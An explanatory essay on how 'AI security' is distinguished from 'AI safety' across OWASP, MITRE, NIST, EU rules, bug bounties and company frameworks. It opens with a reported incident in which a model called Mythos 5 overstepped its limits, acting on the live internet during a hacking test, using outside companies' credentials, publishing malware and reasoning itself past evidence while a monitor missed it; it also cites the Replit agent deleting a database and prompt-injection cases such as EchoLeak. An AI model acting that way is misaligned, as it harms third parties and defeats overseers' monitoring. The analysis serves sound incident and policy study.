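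For the outside companies, these were security breaches. Claude had used their credentials or read their data without permission, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed. But nobody had tried to make Claude misbehave, and Anthropic had asked it to attack only a fictional target. Because the AI system was the attacker, the narrow definition classes the cause as a safety problem. That classification is imperfect, since a hacking test without the usual safeguards is hardly ordinary use.

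Anthropic changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's conduct matches its developer's intentions. The models had received false information about their surroundings and, on this account, believed it. In September Anthropic instead identified two faults in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

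One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 was unable to recognise the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each step, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% of the results as real. The comparison overstates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, as it did for 27% of the results. But the original model had attributed 72% to a simulation, so inability is an unlikely explanation.

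Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, with or without that evidence. If the false belief that the internet wasn't real had been the whole cause, weakening it should have made the model more careful.

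When a line in the previous output stated that the machine was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original route to publication, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns in between. A clearer prompt would probably have helped, but it would not have been reliable over a session of many hours.

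This kind of conduct can also occur when a model's internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute had given it access.

Some of the effects resembled those of an attack on an AI system. Anthropic tested a monitor, another model that reads an agent's reasoning and looks for dangerous behaviour, on records of the incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. An attacker could try to exploit this weakness, but here it appeared without an adversary, and Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal what it was doing.

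Classing the incidents only as a safety problem would hide the outside companies' need to learn of the intrusion, replace the stolen credentials and check what the intruder had changed. Their defences also have to work against an agent whose operator means no harm. Classing the incidents only as security breaches would suggest that closing the connection was enough. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four, but it also wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so 30% may be a poor estimate of how often they would do so on the real internet.

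### Several causes in one event

Suppose a hospital's programmer asks a model for code that calculates medicine doses, and the model recommends a package whose name it made up. An attacker has already published malware under that name. The programmer installs it, the malware corrupts the calculator, and a patient gets the wrong dose. The model's error is a capability failure, the malware is a security exploit, and the wrong dose is a safety consequence. A database of AI incidents that allowed only one label would leave out two of these, and people using it to decide what to fix might overlook the model's error or the attacker.

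The labels work better for causes than for whole events. In the Mythos 5 case, the open connection was a mistake in securing the test environment, the prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and the model acted recklessly. Each cause needed a different repair, and no single label covers all three. An incident record should separately describe the harm to the outside companies, whatever the causes were.

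Classifying causes takes more investigation than classifying events, and the first answer may be wrong. Anthropic had the full transcripts and could rerun the models, yet it changed its explanation within six weeks. A company that buys an agent will usually have less evidence, and may know that its data is gone well before it can tell whether an attacker was involved.

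## How laws, standards, bug bounties and AI companies draw the line

Claude Mythos 5 was the attacker when it published malware on PyPI. Many people would count attacks by AI systems as AI security too, because they use the term for everything that involves both AI and computer security. Others use it mainly for preventing the theft of a developer's models. The narrow definition excludes both attacks by AI systems and model theft.

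### Stolen models and AI hackers

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or consent. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND describe how hard this is to prevent. They draw on a RAND report about protecting weights, which lists 38 ways to attack an AI company, based on a literature review and conversations with about 30 experts. Almost anyone could try some of these attacks, such as leaving infected USB sticks in the company car park, but others need the resources of a state.

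The team also defined five security levels and recommended 167 measures. In Nevo's example, a company at level 3 can keep out attackers who don't work for a government, but it would need level 5 to keep out China.

Most of these attacks don't involve prompts, but distillation does. In distillation, somebody sends a model many questions through its public interface and trains a copycat model on the answers. In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Nevo counts distillation as an attack. The narrow definition doesn't cover it, because each answer may be exactly what the developer wanted and nobody has made the model misbehave.

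Lahav argues that a company can't be safe unless it is secure, because someone who steals the weights can remove many of the safety measures, much as Tom did with the model he downloaded. Even if a closed model withstood every jailbreak in its developer's chat window, a thief could still remove its refusals. The defences covered by the narrow definition therefore depend on protecting the weights.

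Lahav also wants the term to cover hackers' and defenders' use of AI. NIST takes a similarly wide view in a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. KPMG (2026) describes the draft's three focus areas: "Secure" is protecting AI systems, "Defend" is using AI to protect other systems, and "Thwart" is resisting attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives automated incident response as an example of "Defend" and phishing with deepfakes as an example of the attacks "Thwart" is meant to counter.

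Prompt injection falls under "Secure", as does protecting model weights. A bank could therefore spend its "AI security" budget on a filter against prompt injection, on intrusion detection software, or on training staff to be suspicious of phone calls even when they recognize the voice.

### Which term includes the other

Researchers also disagree about how security relates to safety. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, found that some researchers put many security problems under safety, some treat the two as neighbouring fields, and some separate both from alignment. They also found people in the security community who treat safety as part of security.

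Their example of that view is Joseph Thacker, who uses "AI security" as the umbrella term in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*. The term covers alignment, which Thacker defines as preventing AI from killing us, and safety, which means preventing it from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for making bombs. Thacker puts attacks on products that contain a model under "application security", and theft and data poisoning under "model security". Under this scheme, bias is part of AI security, and a jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions is a safety failure.

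Thacker complains that people can't tell from a job advertisement what the job involves, that learners can't find the right material, and that many arguments turn out to be about terminology.

Qi and colleagues propose to distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. Safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. This often gives the same result as asking about intent, but it can also divide a single event. When a stranger's email takes over Alice's assistant, the takeover is a security failure and the harm to Alice is a safety failure. The distinction is useful for describing incidents with several stages, but it leaves no single category for the whole incident.

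Translation adds to the confusion, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). When the United States considered sharing nuclear technology that prevents accidents or attacks, it could often share the safety technology but not the security technology, which might have revealed weaknesses in its own defences. Its negotiators had to specify which they meant. Qi and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings over AI, for example if one country proposes an "AI safety" agreement that covers attacks and another expects it to cover only accidents.

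### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the ten most serious security risks in various kinds of software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection again came first in the August 2026 list for language models. OWASP's definition is wider than Willison's or Schulhoff's because it includes any input, whether from an attacker or a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to SC Media, OWASP also treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, as Schulhoff did until 2024.

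Misinformation is seventh on OWASP's list, up from ninth. OWASP uses the term for wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person's decision or an agent's action, and it names hallucinations and biased data as two of the causes. Its security list therefore includes failures that the narrow definition puts under safety or capability.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how OWASP produced the ranking. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. The two differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

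A made-up example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a list is based on a weighted average of ranks, and one risk is ninth in the vote and first in the incident record. With OWASP's weights, its average is

$$0.75\times 9+0.25\times 1=7$$

With equal weights it would be 5. A list like this partly records what has gone wrong, but mostly what practitioners fear.

OWASP attributes the low number of injections to good defences, which leave fewer successful attacks to be recorded in a public database. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if victims didn't notice that an assistant had leaked their data. The high number for misinformation is good evidence that ordinary errors do real damage. It doesn't show whether those errors are security failures, since errors can be common without an attacker causing them.

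OWASP's better argument for including misinformation is that a wrong answer can now lead directly to a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a serious flaw in a company's code and files an urgent report, which leads an engineer to spend three hours looking for the flaw. An assistant that could also change the code might do more harm.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents in December 2025. Most of its categories describe attacks. "Agent Goal Hijack", for example, includes hidden prompts that make an assistant leak its user's data. But the "Rogue Agents" category covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and its example is the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The hostile prompt in Amazon Q is listed under "Tool Misuse". Under the narrow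 definition, the Amazon case is a security failure and the Replit case is a safety problem, but OWASP assigns both to the security team.

When OWASP (2026) announced its new guidance in September, Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language models, explained this approach by saying that security teams should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforce limits on what it can access, decide and do. This is a strong reason to treat the two cases together when an agent has dangerous tools, because the same limits help with both, but a weaker one for a chatbot without tools, which has little access to limit.

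### MITRE and NIST

MITRE's catalogue of attacks, ATLAS, focuses much more on the attacker. It groups attack techniques under 16 "tactics", which are general aims such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE begins each tactic's description with "The adversary is" and then states what the adversary is trying to do. The catalogue is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies.

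MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes hallucination only as something for attackers to exploit, so it leaves out errors such as an invented birthday that nobody exploits. Its entries *Discover LLM Hallucinations* and *Publish Hallucinated Entities* cover the two steps of slopsquatting, and they include invented web and email addresses as well as packages.

MITRE also uses "jailbreak" more broadly in ATLAS than Wei and colleagues do. The ATLAS entry for *LLM Jailbreak* includes changes to a model's weights as well as prompts. So if Tom counts as an adversary, removing the refusals from his own copy of a model was a jailbreak under ATLAS.

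NIST has published both a narrow text and a broad one. The narrow one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy of attacks. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and gives inaccuracy as an example. Like the narrow definition, it leaves out hallucinations and wrong sums, but it also covers poisoning and attacks on privacy.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker violates. They list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, but indirect prompt injection only under the first three. This makes sense if misuse means a user getting around a system's restrictions, because the user is normally the victim of an indirect injection. Jailbreaks have no separate entry in the index, but they fit best under misuse, where the only entry is prompt injection.

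NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a broad, voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It lists "valid and reliable", "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with several others. A hallucination is a reliability problem, a biased shortlist is a fairness problem and a prompt injection is a security problem. Any of the three can also be a safety problem if it puts somebody in danger. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adds that developers have to balance these characteristics against each other. An organisation that follows this scheme can use "security" narrowly without dropping the other problems, because each has its own heading.

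### European rules and the International AI Safety Report

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and cybersecure. The Act uses "robust" mainly for systems that cope with errors and faults. That includes guarding against feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. Researchers who study adversarial robustness use "robust" to mean resistant to attack, which the Act puts under cybersecurity.

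The cybersecurity requirement concerns unauthorised third parties who try to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The Act mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The stranger who emails Alice is clearly such a third party, but Victor may not be, because the provider allows him to use the chatbot.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, the code uses "security" mainly to mean protecting the models and the computers they run on against theft and unauthorised access. It covers jailbreaks under "safety mitigations", which must hold up when people try to get around them. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.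 Ordinary hallucination and bias are not among them, though developers must also look for other large-scale risks.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments commissioned from a large group of experts, used "safety" as the wider term. In the definitions that Lin and colleagues quote from it, safety includes preventing people from using AI for "nefarious purposes", and security is resilience to "technical interference", such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code. Under these definitions, Victor's misuse is a safety problem. An injection is probably technical interference, though the examples suggest that the definition mainly covered more conventional attacks.

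The table compares these texts. Where a text does not name a failure, the table gives the category that fits its wording best.

| Text | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language models | First of ten security risks | A kind of injection | Misinformation, seventh | A cause of misinformation |
| OWASP, agents | Agent Goal Hijack | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |
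| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | Attack technique | Only if an attacker exploits it | Only if an attacker is involved |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | Misuse | Outside its scope | Outside its scope without an attacker |
| NIST risk framework | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient, or safe | Valid and reliable | Fair |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Cybersecurity | Uncertain | Accuracy | Robustness, for feedback loops |
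| EU code of practice | Depends on the risk it creates | Safety mitigations | Outside the four named risks | Outside the four named risks |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Probably security | Safety, as misuse | Safety | Safety |

The texts agree most about prompt injection and least about jailbreaks. Hallucination is a security matter in its own right only for OWASP.

### Company frameworks and bug bounties

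The leading AI companies have frameworks that set out what they will do before releasing a dangerous model, and the 2025 versions used "security" much as the European code does. Anthropic had a deployment standard, which covered misuse and jailbreaks, and a security standard, which was mainly about preventing the theft of weights. Google DeepMind distinguished deployment mitigations from security mitigations in the same way, and OpenAI listed "safeguards against malicious users" separately from "security controls". In these terms, Victor's jailbreak defeats a safeguard but isn't a security failure, as stealing the model would be.

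The same companies draw a different line in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI has had a bounty for conventional security flaws for several years, and in March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty includes prompt injection by a third party that makes someone's agent leak data or do something harmful, even though this is the clearest example of a security failure in the narrow sense. The label may not matter much to the person reporting the flaw, since the teams running the two programmes review reports together and can pass them from one programme to the other.

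To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, an injection must work at least 50% of the time. This saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attacker can send the same text to thousands of people, so even a 10% success rate would produce many victims. Spira and colleagues measured a 20% success rate in one test, and an attack with that rate would miss the threshold. A company could keep the rule for payments and still fix less reliable injections when it learns of them.

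OpenAI's bug bounty programme doesn't cover ordinary jailbreaks. For example, OpenAI won't pay for getting a model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. It makes exceptions for severe harms, in private campaigns that researchers can apply to join. In one of these, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked for a single universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

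Other companies have made similar choices. Google's separate reward programme for AI flaws, which opened in October 2025, covered injections that leak a victim's data or change their account, but not jailbreaks. In its severity guide for AI flaws, Microsoft also rates injections by their effect on security and leaves harmful content to another process. Anthropic did pay for jailbreaks in May 2025, but it was looking for universal ones that got past its filters blocking help with weapons.

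These rules depend more on who gets hurt than on whether someone attacked the model. A jailbreaker is an adversary, but if the only result is a rude answer that nobody else sees, the companies would rather spend the money elsewhere. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but a jailbreak they won't pay for may still be a security failure, since companies also decline to pay for many trivial flaws in conventional software.

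### Vulnerability numbers

Security teams track software flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. Software companies, their customers and makers of security tools can all use that number to refer to the same flaw. People disagree about whether prompt injections and jailbreaks should get CVE numbers.

Some prompt injections already have CVE identifiers. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, which let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking on anything. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. The attack worked much like the stranger's email to Alice.

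A number is easy to justify here, because there was a particular product, a victim and a path for the data to leave that Microsoft could close. Superhuman's flaw was similar, because the company could change the rule that let its assistant send data to Google Forms.

The underlying weakness is harder to assign a number to, because every product with a language model shares it and it may never have a complete fix. Numbering each successful prompt would be worse, because someone could reword a single jailbreak in thousands of ways and fill the catalogue with entries from which defenders would learn nothing new.

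Assigning a number to a flaw in an online service is useful, despite the objection that customers have nothing to install because the company repairs the flaw on its own servers. Customers can still learn that they may have lost data before the repair, and researchers get a public record.

The most workable rule is probably to assign a vulnerability number to the fixable flaw in the product, such as a missing check on where an assistant can send data. Jailbreaks rarely involve such a flaw, and a severity scale like Anthropic's draft suits them better. The choice of what to number also affects statistics. OWASP took its incidents from public vulnerability databases, so its count omits any injection that never gets an entry. This could be another reason injection ranked so low in the incident record.

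### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's attack taxonomy came out between the two changes, and its title page lists one contributor from the "U.S. AI Safety Institute" and another from the "U.K. AI Security Institute".

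Neither government adopted the narrow definition. The British institute uses "security" in a sense closer to national security. It tests models for jailbreaks, but it also studies how much the models could help someone build a weapon, whether or not that requires a jailbreak.

Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the same month as the British change, reports fears that a narrower approach would leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. He also doubted that the new names would change much, because earlier policy had been largely ineffective. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, noted that British work on preventing sexual images of children appeared to be continuing.

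Experts do not all define AI security the same way. Axios reports that they all agree it means protecting models from outside threats, but Lahav and Nevo argued in the same period for a much wider meaning. Axios also lists jailbreaking among the concerns of a broad view of AI safety, while Schulhoff lists it under AI security.

The critics were right that the British institute would do less about bias, because the government announced this. But the new name was probably not the cause. The government had decided on different priorities and chose a name to suit them, and the institute could have dropped its work on bias under the old name too.

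Events at NIST support this reading. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. NIST is now revising the framework, whose title contains neither "safety" nor "security". A name can still make such changes harder to notice. People may ask why an "AI Safety Institute" ignores biased medical systems, but they have less reason to expect an "AI Security Institute" to work on them.

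### Budgets, staff and liability

Definitions can decide who gets research money. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on protecting them from adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA had a programme for that research. Separate budgets ensure that each subject gets some money, and Lin and colleagues think that clear categories help funders set priorities. But a study that covers both subjects, like Ford and colleagues' work on how random noise and deliberate attacks expose the same weaknesses, might not fit either programme.

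A single budget or rule for everything called "safety" can lead people to forget about attackers. In the United States, for example, medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

Qi and colleagues saw the same neglect in AI. They found that Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses concerned attacks on AI. Counting words is crude, since a company can test for attacks under another name. The complaint also applies less to some developers today, such as Anthropic, whose recent system cards report injection tests in detail.

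A company's definition of AI security affects who does the work. A security team that follows OWASP's list becomes responsible for misinformation. It can limit what an agent does with a wrong answer, but it may know little about making the answer right. Under the narrow definition, the team can concentrate on attackers, but someone else has to handle errors that attackers could exploit, such as invented package names. The narrow definition therefore works best in a company that has assigned those errors to another team. A small company with one security engineer and no other team to handle them may be better off with OWASP's list.

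The most expensive consequence could be legal liability. Qi and colleagues compare two hypothetical companies under American law, and warn that liability for AI is unsettled. If the first company releases a model without safeguards and the model causes harm, a court could hold the company liable. If the second follows best practice but users get around its safeguards and do harm, a court might decide that the users, rather than the company, caused the harm. The second company could also point out that the industry has no settled standard for stopping such attacks.

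This gives companies a reason to describe a failure as an attack. If a chatbot gives Victor weapon instructions at his first request, the provider had no working safeguard, but if he had to try 50 prompts, the provider can present itself as a victim. The distinction is partly fair, because a company that tried to prevent harm deserves better treatment than one that didn't, but a weak filter shouldn't be enough to shift the blame to the user.

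The argument is also much weaker for prompt injection. Alice didn't get around any safeguard when she asked for a summary of her mail. Security agencies and researchers have warned for years that strangers may plant instructions, so a company that gives an assistant both private data and a way to send it out knows the risk. Calling the leak a security failure rightly treats the stranger as the attacker, but it should not excuse the company for leaving the assistant able to send him Alice's data.
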